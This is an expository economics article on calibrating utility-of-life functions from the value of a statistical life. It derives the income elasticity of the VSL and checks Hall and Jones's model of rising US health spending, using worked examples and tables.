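# Rising health spending and the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life as tests of utility-of-life calibrations

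## The value of a statistical life and the constant in the utility function

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Governments use it to judge whether a safety rule or pollution limit is worth its cost. Economists also use it in models that weigh consumption against survival, including models of medical research, national health spending and the dangers of advanced AI. The utility function in these models must assign a value to being alive, and economists usually set that value using a single observation, today's VSL.

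The function has a second parameter, which sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Economists usually take its value from research on saving and investment. With both parameters set, the function predicts how fast the value of life rises as people grow richer and what share of their spending goes to health. These predictions can be tested because data exist on both and were not used to set the parameters.

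### Prices for small risks

Suppose 1,000 people each pay $2,000 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 1,000. Together they pay $2 million and save one life on average, so the VSL is $2 million. Robert Hall and Charles Jones use the same arithmetic to calculate the cost of saving a life through medical care in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), the paper that derived the two predictions together.

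The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that the value of a statistical life does not measure what a person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of someone they could name. The agency has proposed renaming it the "value of mortality risk", partly because the older name suggests a choice between money and someone's life.

Most estimates come from hedonic wage studies, which use labour market data to infer the VSL from the extra pay workers want for riskier jobs. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives the example of workers who want an extra $500 a year to take a job with a 1 in 10,000 higher annual chance of a fatal accident, which implies a VSL of $5 million. Stated-preference studies instead use surveys to find out what people would pay for lower risk. The EPA's standing guidance draws on 26 studies, 21 of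 wages and five of stated preferences. Hall and Jones found estimates from about $2 million to $9 million in the literature of their day and chose $3 million for their baseline.

A person who escapes death gains their remaining years, so the simplest way to convert a VSL into a value per year of life is to divide it by those years. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a study of how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, Jones (2023) divides a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old by 40 remaining years to get $250,000 per year.

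### Why a constant matters when survival is at stake

Flow utility is the satisfaction a person gets from a year lived at consumption c. The models discussed here write it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or, in the special case γ = 1, as u(c) = ū + log c, with the natural logarithm.

The parameter γ measures the curvature of utility. It is the percentage by which marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, falls when consumption rises by one percent. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three-quarters if γ is 2 and by seven-eighths if γ is 3. In finance, γ measures aversion to risk and is called relative risk aversion. In macroeconomics, it determines how readily people shift consumption from one year to another. Hall and Jones consider 2 a reasonable value, based on research into saving over time, asset prices and labour supply.

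None of those choices depends on the constant ū, called the intercept. Someone deciding whether to spend a bonus now or save it for next year compares two plans that each contain two years of life, so the intercept enters both plans twice and cancels. It does not cancel when the plans differ in length, because each extra year of life adds another ū.

*The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (Rosen, 1988) presents a one-period case in which a person survives with probability p and gets utility a(c), or dies and gets a constant M. Expected utility is p·a(c) + (1−p)·M. Subtracting M from the utility of both outcomes leaves the ranking of every gamble unchanged and reduces the expression to p·u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M and death has a utility of zero. That zero is a choice of scale, but the difference in utility between life and death is a real feature of the person's preferences, and the constant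 ū captures it.

The next step turns utility into money. One more year alive adds u(c) to lifetime utility, and one more dollar adds u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The year is therefore worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. A higher ū raises the top of that fraction and leaves the bottom alone, so it makes life more valuable relative to goods without altering any choice among goods. Jones then divides by consumption to get the value-of-life ratio, v:

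v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ),

or ū + log c when γ = 1. The second form follows from the first because u′(c) = c^(−γ), so that u′(c)·c = c^(1−γ).

If utility were proportional to consumption, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth what a person consumes in it. Curvature usually raises the ratio. The denominator is the whole year's consumption multiplied by the low worth of the last dollar, while the numerator includes the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, at their full worth. Jones likens the difference to consumer surplus, the gap between what a buyer would have paid for something and its price.

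This way of valuing a year suits a person who spends what he or she earns. Rosen's person without earnings must spread a fixed fortune over any added years, and so would pay at most u(c)/u′(c) − c for a year. Such a person pays for safety only if v is above 1. Earnings in the added year raise the amount the person would pay, and when they equal consumption, the value is again u(c)/u′(c). Murphy and Topel add earnings and subtract consumption, so a year in which someone saves is worth more than u(c)/u′(c).

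### Setting the intercept

When γ is above one, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows. Without a positive intercept ū, flow utility would therefore be negative at every level of consumption, and death would always be preferable. With the intercept, flow utility approaches ū as consumption rises but never exceeds it.

To find ū, Jones divides the $250,000 value of a life-year by American consumption of about $40,000 per person, which gives 6.25, and rounds the result to 6. If consumption is measured in units of today's average, c = 1 now and the formula becomes v = ū + 1/(1−γ). Setting v to 6 then gives a ū of 7 for γ = 2, 6.5 for γ = 3, and 6 for log utility.

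With γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and would reach 6.5 if consumption doubled and 6.9 if consumption rose tenfold. No amount of future growth can raise it by more than a sixth. With γ = 3, the limit is a twelfth. Log utility has no upper limit, but consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to take flow utility from 6 to 12. Each extra year of life, by contrast, adds a full u(c) however many years came before. This difference underlies both Jones's results on AI and the prediction about health spending.

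The value of v has stayed close to 6 as prices and incomes have risen. The US Department of Transportation (DOT), in *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), puts the VSL at $10.2 million for 2017 and, in its latest update, at $14.2 million for 2025. Average consumption rose from $40,662 to $61,285 over the same period, according to *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*, a series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. Spread over 40 years, the official values imply a v of about 6.3 in 2017 and 5.8 in 2025. This stability doesn't show how people's valuations respond to income, because DOT calculates each year's figure by adjusting an older one for prices and real incomes.

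Dividing by 40 is a shortcut that treats a year at age 79 as worth as much today as the coming year. Discounting future years at 3 percent would make the 40 years equivalent to about 23, raise the value of a life-year to about $430,000 and bring v close to 11. Murphy and Topel do discount, but they start from a lower VSL of $6.3 million. For a 50-year-old man who earns and spends $60,000, they get $373,000 a year, or 6.2 times his spending. So 6 is a sensible round number, though a different discount rate or reading of the wage studies could easily change it by half.

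The calibration works less well at consumption levels far below the American average. With γ = 2 and an intercept of 7, flow utility falls to zero at one-seventh of today's consumption, about $5,700 a year, and below that level the function implies that death is better than life. The threshold is about $11,100 with γ = 3 and roughly $100 with log utility. Rosen identified another oddity just above such a threshold. In his setting, survivors divide the wealth of those who die, so greater risk makes survivors richer, and a person without earnings whose v lies between 0 and 1 would accept more danger for that reason. With γ = 2, this range extends up to about $11,400. Many people live on less than these amounts and plainly want to go on living, which is one reason to doubt that a highly curved function fitted to the average American describes anyone much poorer.

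### What one VSL cannot settle

For each value of γ, a different intercept reproduces the same VSL. In their robustness checks, Hall and Jones held the VSL at $3 million and obtained intercepts of 131.87 for γ = 1.01, 30.53 for γ = 1.5, 26.00 for γ = 2 and 22.12 for γ = 2.5. They measure consumption in different units from Jones, so their intercepts are not comparable with his 7. Most of the 131.87 offsets the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which is close to −100 when γ is 1.01.

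The problem remains when it is stated in other terms. Murphy and Topel specify a subsistence level instead of an explicit intercept. This is the consumption at which life is only just worth living, expressed as a fraction of current consumption, and they report knowing of no formal evidence on what that fraction is. In their calculations, a life-year is worth $314,000 both when subsistence is 5 percent of current consumption and curvature is about 0.9, and when subsistence is 10 percent and curvature is about 1.1. A more precise VSL would sharpen the intercept that goes with each γ but would not help choose among the γs.

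The candidates separate once consumption changes. The table applies the three intercepts found above to people at half of today's American average, at the average and at twice the average. (With v at exactly 6, a life-year today is worth $240,000, slightly less than Jones's round figure.)

| Curvature γ | Intercept ū | Life-year at $20,000 | Life-year at $40,000 | Life-year at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
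| 1 (log) | 6 | $106,000 | $240,000 | $535,000 |
| 2 | 7 | $50,000 | $240,000 | $1,040,000 |
| 3 | 6.5 | $22,500 | $240,000 | $2,040,000 |

Doubling consumption from today's level multiplies the value of a life-year by a little over two with log utility, more than four with γ = 2 and more than eight with γ = 3. Differences this large should be visible in data on people with different incomes, which are plentiful. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* reports mean VSLs of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries, and describes income as perhaps the most important determinant of the VSL.

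Health spending offers a separate check. If the value of a year of life grows faster than income, a society has reason to spend a rising share of its resources on extending life as it gets richer, as long as medicine can still do so.

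## How fast the value of life should rise with income

The income elasticity of the VSL, ε, is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. For a person who spends all of a steady income and has a fixed number of years left, the VSL is a fixed multiple of the value of a life-year, so the two rise at the same rate, and the utility function alone determines ε. Unless a source is named, the figures below are new calculations from Jones's calibration.

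### Deriving the elasticity

Write V for the value of a life-year, so that V(c) = u(c)/u′(c). The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus that of the bottom:

log V = log u(c) − log u′(c).

An elasticity is the change in one logarithm per unit change in another. Differentiating both terms with respect to log c gives

ε = u′(c)c/u(c) − u″(c)c/u′(c).

The first term is the percentage gain in flow utility from one percent more consumption. It is the value-of-life ratio v turned upside down, or 1/v. The second term, with its minus sign, is the percentage fall in marginal utility, which is γ by definition. Hence

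ε = γ + 1/v.

Growth in consumption therefore raises the value of a year of life in two ways. The year itself becomes a little better, and each dollar that a person would give up for it matters less to them. At today's American average, where v is 6, the first effect adds only 0.17 to the elasticity. The second adds γ, so the elasticity is 1.17 with log utility (γ = 1), 2.17 with γ = 2 and 3.17 with γ = 3.

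Applying a 1 percent rise in consumption to the calibrated function confirms the middle figure. With γ = 2 and an intercept of 7, raising consumption from $40,000 to $40,400 lifts flow utility from 6 to about 6.01, or 0.17 percent, and lowers marginal utility by 1.97 percent. The value of a life-year therefore rises from $240,000 to about $245,200, or 2.18 percent.

Hall and Jones reach the same result by another route. Their equation for the value of a life-year is, in the notation used here,

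V = ū·c^γ − c/(γ−1),

and they observe that when γ is above 1 its growth rate approaches γ times the growth rate of consumption "from above". The second term explains why. It holds V down, but it grows only in proportion to c, while the first term grows with c^γ and soon dwarfs it. Differentiating the equation gives an elasticity of γ + c/V, and c/V is 1/v. As people get richer v rises, 1/v shrinks and only γ is left.

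| Curvature γ | ε at $8,000 | ε at $20,000 | ε at $40,000 | ε at $80,000 | Limit as consumption grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.40 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 3 | none (utility is negative) | 3.89 | 3.17 | 3.04 | 3 |

Jones (2011), in *Life and Growth*, a study of how fast an economy should grow when new technologies can kill, shows that when γ is below 1, the percentage gain in utility from one percent more consumption settles at 1 − γ instead of falling to zero. The value-of-life ratio then settles at 1/(1 − γ), and ε tends to γ + (1 − γ), which is 1. In the long run, the value of life therefore rises in proportion to income for any γ below 1.

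The main result doesn't depend on this particular utility function. Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations*, models a person who survives the current period with some probability and may care about leaving money to heirs. Hammitt assumes only that survival is better than death, that an extra dollar is worth more to the living than as a bequest, and that the person does not like financial gambles. The elasticity is again the sum of a positive term and the person's relative risk aversion, and it reduces to γ + 1/v when bequests have no value. A measured ε is therefore an upper bound on γ, even if v is not 6. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with studies of financial choices, which often put γ well above the elasticities that economists measure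 in labour markets.

### Working back from a measured elasticity

Solving the formula for γ gives γ = ε − 1/v. An estimate of ε and a value for v therefore determine the curvature, γ, and then the intercept. The next table calculates both at v = 6, with consumption again measured in units of today's American average.

| Measured ε | Implied γ | Implied intercept ū | v after consumption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
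| 0.5 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.17 | 1 (log) | 6 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| 2.17 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

An elasticity of exactly 1 implies a γ of 0.83. At that curvature 1/(1−γ) is 6, so the function matches today's VSL without an intercept. Flow utility is then proportional to the sixth root of consumption, and a life-year is worth six years' consumption at every income. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value of life rises more slowly than income, so the ratio v falls towards 1.5 as people get richer.

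When v is 6, log utility predicts an elasticity of 1.17, so an estimate a little over 1 is no evidence for γ = 2. Hall and Jones call it a strong prediction of their model that the VSL should rise faster than income. That prediction does rule out low curvature, but it is consistent with every γ above 0.83. A finding that the VSL grows about twice as fast as income would favour their preferred γ of 2, and they cite two studies in their conclusion that report this. Log utility and γ = 2 lead to very different advice on Jones's question about AI, so the evidence has to distinguish an ε near 1.2 from one near 2.2.

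The estimate of γ depends much less on the level of the VSL than on its income elasticity, ε. If better wage studies showed that v was 3 or 12 instead of 6, we would subtract 0.33 or 0.08 from ε instead of 0.17, and an elasticity of 1.5 would imply a γ of 1.17 or 1.42 instead of 1.33. An error in ε, however, changes γ by the same amount.

### A country with one-fifth of American consumption

These functions differ greatly at low incomes. Suppose the American VSL is $10 million, and that people in another country live as long as Americans but consume $8,000 a year, one-fifth of Jones's figure for the United States.

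If ε is 1 throughout, the VSL at $8,000 of consumption is $2 million, one-fifth of its level at $40,000. Under log utility, v falls from 6 to 6 + log(0.2), or 4.39. A life-year is then worth 4.39 times annual consumption, which is itself one-fifth as high, so the VSL is about $1.5 million. With γ = 2, v falls to 7 × 0.2 − 1, or 0.4, and the VSL to $0.13 million. With γ = 3, flow utility is negative at $8,000, so the calculation no longer gives a positive VSL.

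The first three figures imply that a person in the poorer country would pay $200, $146 or $13 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which is 2.5 percent, 1.8 percent or less than 0.2 percent of their consumption. An American would pay $1,000, or 2.5 percent of consumption.

Some fall in that percentage is plausible. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) examines how to apply estimates from rich countries to poor ones. If the VSL did not fall with income, the American figure of $6.3 million would imply that a person with the average income in sub-Saharan Africa, about $1,900, would give up a third of a year's income for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in the risk of death. Hammitt and Robinson call this nonsensical for someone who still has to pay for food, shelter and basic health care. An elasticity of 1 would keep the payment at the American share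 of income, 1.4 percent. They think the share might well be lower among the very poor, which requires an elasticity above 1.

They also propose that a person's VSL should be at least the present value of their future consumption, because life is worth more than the goods in it. In the notation here, v should not fall below 1. South Africa, with about one-fifth of American income, passes this test in their calculations even at an elasticity of 2, where its VSL would be $273,900 and its future consumption would be worth $132,517. India and Kenya fail at that elasticity. Jones's function with γ = 2 does worse on this test than a constant elasticity of 2, because its elasticity rises as consumption falls. With South Africa's relative income and the same American VSL, it gives a VSL of about $100,000, which is below the minimum.

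Hammitt and Robinson's derivation of the floor assumes diminishing marginal utility and also that a life with no consumption is no worse than death. Calibrated functions with γ of 1 or more violate the second assumption, so the floor need not hold for them. *Life and Growth* describes the consumption level at which utility turns negative as very low and safe to ignore. That is reasonable for a paper about growth in rich economies, but the $5,700 threshold for γ = 2 is not far below the $8,000 in this example. Either people at $8,000 are willing to pay very little for their own safety, or the function has the wrong shape there.

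### From the formula to measured values

The formula describes the value of a life-year at one level of consumption. Studies instead report the VSL, usually against income rather than consumption and often across wide gaps in income. Each of these three differences affects the γ that a reader should infer.

**Length of life.** Richer people tend to live longer and so have more years to lose. If the VSL is the value of a life-year multiplied by the years left, some of its rise with income reflects those extra years, and the implied γ should be slightly lower. Hammitt gives remaining life expectancy at age 45 as 36 years in the United States and 30 in Ethiopia, while American GDP per person is about 70 times higher. Across that income gap, the six extra years add only 0.04 to the elasticity.

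Even the direction of the adjustment to γ is uncertain. Hammitt notes that a person living on fixed savings has to stretch them over a longer life, which makes each dollar more valuable and can lower the VSL. *Health Risk and the Value of Life* derives a condition under which the VSL rises when life expectancy falls, and reports that many standard utility functions meet it. If so, shorter lives would be raising the VSL in poor countries, and the implied γ should go up instead.

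The risk of dying in the current year matters even less. Hammitt shows that its effect on the VSL cannot exceed the ratio of the two populations' survival probabilities. If 99.9 percent of one population and 99 percent of the other survive the year, the effect is under one percent. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) likewise finds that small background risks have a negligible effect on the VSL, although large ones can change it substantially.

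**Discounting.** If everyone discounts the future at the same rate, all VSLs change by nearly the same factor and ε barely changes. But discounting raises v, to about 11 at a rate of 3 percent, so the amount to subtract falls from 0.17 to 0.09 and the implied γ rises by 0.08. If poorer people discount the future more heavily than richer people, this also lowers their VSLs. The measured ε then overstates the effect of consumption, and γ should be lower.

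**Income and consumption.** The formula needs the response to consumption. If consumption rises by m percent when income rises by one percent, an elasticity measured against income has to be divided by m before anything is subtracted:

γ = ε/m − 1/v.

Within a country, m is probably below 1, because people with high incomes save more and many of them are earning more than they usually do. When m is below 1, the correction raises γ. For example, if m were 0.7, an income elasticity of 1 would imply a γ of 1.26 instead of 0.83.

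The correction can go the other way between countries. In Hammitt's figures, the United States is about 20 times richer than Vietnam by GDP per person but about 30 times richer by household consumption, because Vietnam invested a larger share of its output and its government supplied more of what people consumed. That makes m about 1.14. An elasticity of 1.5 measured against GDP becomes 1.31 against household consumption, and the implied γ drops from 1.33 to 1.15. For Ethiopia the two ratios are about 70 and 75, so the correction is very small.

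The choice of income measure can affect the elasticity more than any other correction. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, followed wages and workplace deaths in Taiwan for 16 years. Their simplest comparison gives an elasticity of 4.0 to 4.8 when they measure income by household earnings and 2.4 to 3.0 when they use GDP per person. The VSLs are the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the income measure. Separately, they regard both ranges as biased upwards by workers' choice of jobs.

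**Local and average elasticities.** Comparing a rich country with a poor one gives the average elasticity over the incomes between them, but the calibrated elasticity varies over that range. In the one-fifth example with γ = 2, it is 2.17 at the higher income and 4.50 at the lower, and it averages 2.68. Subtracting 0.17 from that average would give a γ of 2.52 instead of the true value of 2. With log utility, the average is 1.19 and the error is only 0.03.

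The correction therefore lowers γ when the measured elasticity is above 1, and lowers it more at higher elasticities. Over a fivefold income gap, an average elasticity of 1.5 implies a γ of 1.25 instead of 1.33, and an average of 2 implies 1.62 instead of 1.83. The correction is zero at an elasticity of 1 and raises γ at lower elasticities. An average of 0.5, for example, implies 0.38 instead of 0.33.

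All of this assumes the function is right at both ends of the range. If Hammitt and Robinson's floor holds and v never drops below 1, the average elasticity cannot exceed 2.1 between the United States and a country with one-fifth of its consumption, or 1.4 where the gap is seventyfold. The elasticity among the rich could then be much higher than a modest average across a very wide gap, and the γ that fits Americans would be higher than the calculation suggests.

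Economists usually call something a luxury if, at a given price, the amount people buy rises by a larger percentage than their income. This means its income elasticity of demand is above 1. The elasticity ε instead measures how much more people would pay for the same small cut in risk as their income rises. Hammitt and Robinson warn that either elasticity can be above 1 while the other is below 1.

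The income elasticity of demand for safety depends on both ε, the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, and how quickly the value of further safety falls as a person acquires more. If that value falls by k percent for each one percent of extra safety, the demand elasticity is roughly ε/k, at a fixed price and ignoring the effect of the purchase on the rest of the budget. An ε of 0.5 with a k of 0.4 gives a demand elasticity of 1.25, which makes safety a luxury in the usual sense. A higher ε of 2 gives a demand elasticity of only 0.5 if k is 4.

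Putting a demand elasticity straight into the formula would therefore give a γ that is too high if k is below 1 and too low if k is above 1. Using health spending requires the same care, because how much a richer society spends depends both on what it would pay for another year of life and on how many more years the money can buy.

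## Hall and Jones's model of the rising health share

Hall and Jones set out to explain why health care's share of American spending rose. Measured against private consumption plus government purchases, which leaves out investment, it rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 9.4 percent by 1975 and had reached 15.4 percent by 2000. Over the same period, life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. Hall and Jones ask what share a country should spend on health to maximize its people's lifetime utility, and whether that share should rise with income.

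### Choosing between goods and years

In Hall and Jones's simplest model, which they call static, everyone is identical and faces the same risk of death at every age. Health status, x, is the inverse of the mortality rate. If one person in 80 dies each year, x is 80, and life expectancy is also 80 years. With constant consumption, c, and no discounting, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of each year, or x·u(c).

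The person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and health spending h. Health spending produces health status through a function x = f(h). Moving a dollar from consumption to health costs x·u′(c) in lifetime utility and gains f′(h)·u(c). At the best split the two are equal:

f′(h)·u(c) = f(h)·u′(c).

Multiplying both sides by h and dividing by f(h)·u′(c) gives

h = η·u(c)/u′(c), where η = f′(h)·h/f(h).

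The new term, η, is the health production elasticity, which is the percentage gain in health status from one percent more health spending. The rest of the right-hand side is the value of a life-year. If a life-year is worth $240,000 and η is 0.03, the best level of health spending is $7,200 per person.

Dividing by consumption turns the value of a life-year into the value-of-life ratio, v. If s is the health share, h/c equals s/(1−s), and so

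s/(1−s) = η·v.

The health share therefore depends on the product of η, which measures how well medicine works, and v, which also determines how the VSL changes with income. If η stays fixed, the share rises whenever v rises, which happens when the value of a life-year grows faster than consumption.

Jones (2005), in *More Life vs. More Goods*, describes a choice between adding months to life and consuming more in the current month. Only the extra consumption loses value as it accumulates, so a person who keeps getting richer should buy more of both but devote a growing share of spending to extra months.

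### What happens when consumption doubles

The health share in 2000 was 15.4 percent, which means that health spending was 0.182 times consumption. If v is 6, dividing 0.182 by 6 gives a production elasticity of 0.030. This assumes that Americans were spending the right amount on health that year.

If consumption doubles while the production elasticity stays at 0.030, then with γ = 2, v rises from 6 to 13, health spending becomes 0.394 times consumption, and the health share reaches 28 percent. The table gives the results for other values of γ.

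| Curvature γ | v after consumption doubles | Health share after doubling | Fall in production elasticity that would keep the share at 15.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (ε = 1) | 6 | 15.4% | none |
| 1 (log) | 6.7 | 17% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 9.3 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 13 | 28% | 54% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 44% | 76% |

Income has to more than double in most of these cases, because a growing part of it goes to health spending. With γ = 2, income rises 2.4-fold. If income itself doubled, the health share would reach 26 percent. After fifty years of growth at 2.31 percent a year, the American average from 1950 to 2000, the share would reach 33 percent.

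The last column of the table concerns what Hall and Jones call a race. As people get richer, the marginal utility of consumption falls, which pushes the health share up, but each further dollar of health spending may extend life by less, which holds the share down. A one percent rise in consumption raises v by ε − 1 percent, where ε is the elasticity of the value of a life-year, so the share rises only if the production elasticity falls by less than that. With log utility, ε − 1 is 0.17 at today's consumption, and a modest fall in the production elasticity is enough to stop the rise. With γ = 2 it is 1.17, and the fall would have to be much larger. In the extreme case where no treatment could keep anyone alive beyond 100, extra health spending would eventually have no effect, and spending would stop growing.

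Spending can have diminishing returns even when the elasticity is constant. If x = A(zh)^θ, where z is the productivity of medical care and θ is below 1, each extra dollar buys less than the last, but one percent more spending always raises health status by θ percent. Better medicine lengthens life without changing the optimal health share, because the elasticity does not depend on z. The 2004 draft of Hall and Jones also considers a function in which health status rises with the logarithm of zh. With that function, the elasticity falls as life expectancy rises, and medical progress can lower the optimal share.

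The eightieth year of life may add less to a lifetime than the fortieth. Hall and Jones allow for this by replacing x·u(c) with x^α·u(c), where α is below 1. The right-hand side of the formula becomes α·η·v. A low α reduces the optimal share at every income, but because α is constant, it does not change how fast the ratio of health spending to consumption grows.

In their 2004 draft, Hall and Jones fit the static model to the data. They estimate θ from the growth of health spending and life expectancy, assuming that medical productivity rose by one percent a year and that nothing else lengthened lives, and get an elasticity of 0.0438. They then assume that spending was optimal in both 1950 and 2000 and solve for the preferences that would make it so, which gives a curvature of 1.71. Their figures imply that v rose from about 1.3 to 4.2 between those years.

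That is a direct estimate of curvature from health spending, and it can be checked with the formulas above. Between 1950 and 2000, the ratio of health spending to consumption rose 3.3-fold while consumption rose 2.8-fold. If the production elasticity was constant, the value of a life-year must have had an average elasticity of about 2.15. Setting v to 6 in 2000, as in Jones's later calibration, gives a curvature of 1.84 instead of 1.71. Both values are close to the conventional 2. But the estimate attributes the whole rise in the share to income, so it is too high if insurance or new technology caused part of the rise.

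### Mortality by age

The full model divides the population into 20 five-year age groups, from 0–4 to 95–99, and follows them at 11 dates from 1950 to 2000. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who gives everyone equal weight, chooses consumption and health spending for each group. The planner discounts future utility and knows that income will grow. Everyone contributes the same resources whatever their age, and births are constant.

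In most scenarios health spending affects only survival. The planner then gives people of all ages the same consumption, since a dollar of goods adds the same utility at any age, but spends different amounts on their health. At each age, the planner increases health spending until the cost of saving one more life equals the value of that life. This value includes the utility of the person's remaining years and the resources they will produce, minus what they will consume. Progress against one cause of death therefore raises the optimal spending on others, because it leaves people with more years to lose.

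Each age group has its own production function for health:

x = A(z·h·w)^θ.

The variable x is the inverse of mortality from causes other than accidents and homicides, and h is again health spending. The factor z represents any medical progress beyond the general progress of the economy, and w represents everything else that affects survival, such as education, pollution and smoking. The constants A and θ differ by age group, and θ is the group's health production elasticity.

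Estimating θ is difficult because health spending rose at the same time as technology and living conditions improved. Hall and Jones therefore assume that technology and increased health spending together caused two-thirds of the trend decline in mortality, and that w caused the other third. In the baseline, θ is in effect two-thirds of the growth rate of health status divided by the growth rate of health spending. If health status at some age improved by 2 percent a year while spending on that age grew by 4.5 percent, θ would be about 0.30.

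The resulting elasticities range from 0.25 to 0.40 for the very young and the middle-aged and fall to 0.042 for the oldest group. Their standard errors are small but are calculated as if the two-thirds were known. If the true fraction were one-half, every elasticity would be a quarter lower.

Averaged across ages, technological change accounts for 35 percent of the fall in mortality in the baseline, the larger share of income going to health for 32 percent, and other causes for 33 percent. Hall and Jones defend this split with mixed evidence. Many studies that compare patients, hospitals or regions find little benefit from additional medical spending, but researchers studying heart disease attribute a large part of the fall in deaths to specific treatments. Hall and Jones concede that calling this a consensus would be a stretch.

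Later work supports a large role for medicine, but the exact fraction remains uncertain. Fonseca, Michaud and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for the Rise of Health Spending and Longevity*, estimate a model of individual lives that includes changes in income, insurance, smoking and obesity. They attribute half of the American gain in life expectancy between 1965 and 2005 to technological progress.

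### The cost of saving a life

Once θ is known, the cost of saving one more life can be calculated from spending and deaths, without the utility function. Dividing total health spending on an age group by its number of deaths from causes other than accidents and homicides gives average spending per death. Raising spending by one percent prevents θ percent of those deaths, so the marginal cost of saving a life is average spending per death divided by θ. With an elasticity of 0.25, it is four times the average.

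| Age | Cost of saving a life, 1950 | Cost of saving a life, 2000 | Annual growth, 1950–2000 | Cost per year of life saved, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | $10,000 | $590,000 | 7.8% | $8,000 |
| 20–24 | $1,170,000 | $8,520,000 | 4.0% | $155,000 |
| 40–44 | $160,000 | $1,890,000 | 4.9% | $52,000 |
| 50–54 | $70,000 | $1,050,000 | 5.4% | $39,000 |
| 60–64 | $50,000 | $880,000 | 5.9% | $47,000 |
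| 80–84 | $40,000 | $750,000 | 6.1% | $125,000 |
| 90–94 | $50,000 | $820,000 | 5.6% | $379,000 |

All amounts are in 2000 dollars. In 2000, saving the life of a 40-year-old cost about $1.9 million, or $2.5 million if medicine and technology account for only half of the mortality decline. In their 2004 draft, Hall and Jones estimated the cost at $1.4 million, mainly because they attributed just over 80 percent of the decline to increased health spending.

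These costs are close to the lowest published estimates of the VSL. The country was therefore spending about the right amount on 40-year-olds if those estimates are right, and too little if the higher ones are. The estimated costs also imply that a dollar spent on children under five bought almost 50 times as much extra life as a dollar spent on people in their early nineties.

The growth rates in the table are more robust than the levels, because θ is constant over time and drops out of them. The cost of saving a 40-year-old rose by 4.9 percent a year, 2.1 times as fast as income. For the other ages in the table, the cost rose 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast as income. If spending on 40-year-olds was optimal throughout, their VSL must have risen as fast as the cost of saving them. If it rose more slowly, Americans in 1950 spent too little on health compared with Americans in 2000.

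### Nine scenarios

Hall and Jones need preferences as well as a production function to find the optimal share. Their baseline sets γ to 2 and discounts utility by about 1.7 percent a year, a rate consistent with that γ and a 6 percent return on savings. With these values, the intercept, ū, must be 26 to give people aged 35 to 39 a VSL of $3 million in 2000.

Eight further scenarios each change one part of the baseline. The simulations use actual income up to 2000 and income growth of 2.31 percent a year after that. The baseline figure for 2050 comes from a 2013 research summary by Jones.

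| Scenario | Change | Optimal health share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline: γ = 2, VSL of $3 million | About 33% in 2050 |
| 2 | γ = 2.5 | Rises faster than the baseline |
| 3 | γ = 1.5 | Rises more slowly than the baseline |
| 4 | γ = 1.01 (close to log) | Falls gradually, to 23% in 2050 |
| 5 | VSL of $4 million | Well above the baseline |
| 6 | VSL of $5 million | 28% already in 2000 |
| 7 | Health also improves the quality of life | Well above the baseline |
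| 8 | Medical technology improves one percentage point a year faster | Below the baseline, close to the actual share in 2000 |
| 9 | Medicine and technology explain half of the mortality decline | Below the baseline, close to the actual share in 2000 |

In most of the scenarios, the optimal health share exceeds 30 percent by 2050, with a range of 23 to 45 percent across all of them. Changing the curvature mainly affects how steeply the share rises, while the other changes mainly shift the whole path up or down. The four paths with different curvatures cross around 2010 because all four use the same VSL for 2000.

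The health share falls in the fourth scenario, whereas in the static example log utility raised it slightly, from 15.4 to 17 percent. The static example held the production elasticity fixed. In the full model each age group keeps its own elasticity, but more people survive to the ages at which medicine achieves least, so the average elasticity falls by enough to outweigh the small rise in v. Since the share falls to 23 percent by 2050, it must start higher, so a planner with nearly logarithmic utility would have spent more than four times the actual share on health in 1950. No plausible change in the VSL would make the share rise as it does in the data.

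In this model, the optimal health share rises only if curvature is noticeably above 1. The Jones summary says more loosely that the mechanism holds for log utility or any greater curvature. That is correct for the value of life relative to consumption, but a rising health share also requires that the production elasticity does not fall too much.

The seventh scenario adds a benefit from being healthy to the benefit of being alive. Hall and Jones base the size of the health benefit on surveys that compare years in poor health with years in good health. Relative to 1 for newborns, the weight on a year of life in these surveys is 0.94 at age 20, 0.73 at 65 and 0.62 at 85. Matched to these weights, the model implies that a 65-year-old would give up 82 percent of consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old. This share is so large because, with γ = 2, the last four-fifths of consumption is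 worth little compared with being well.

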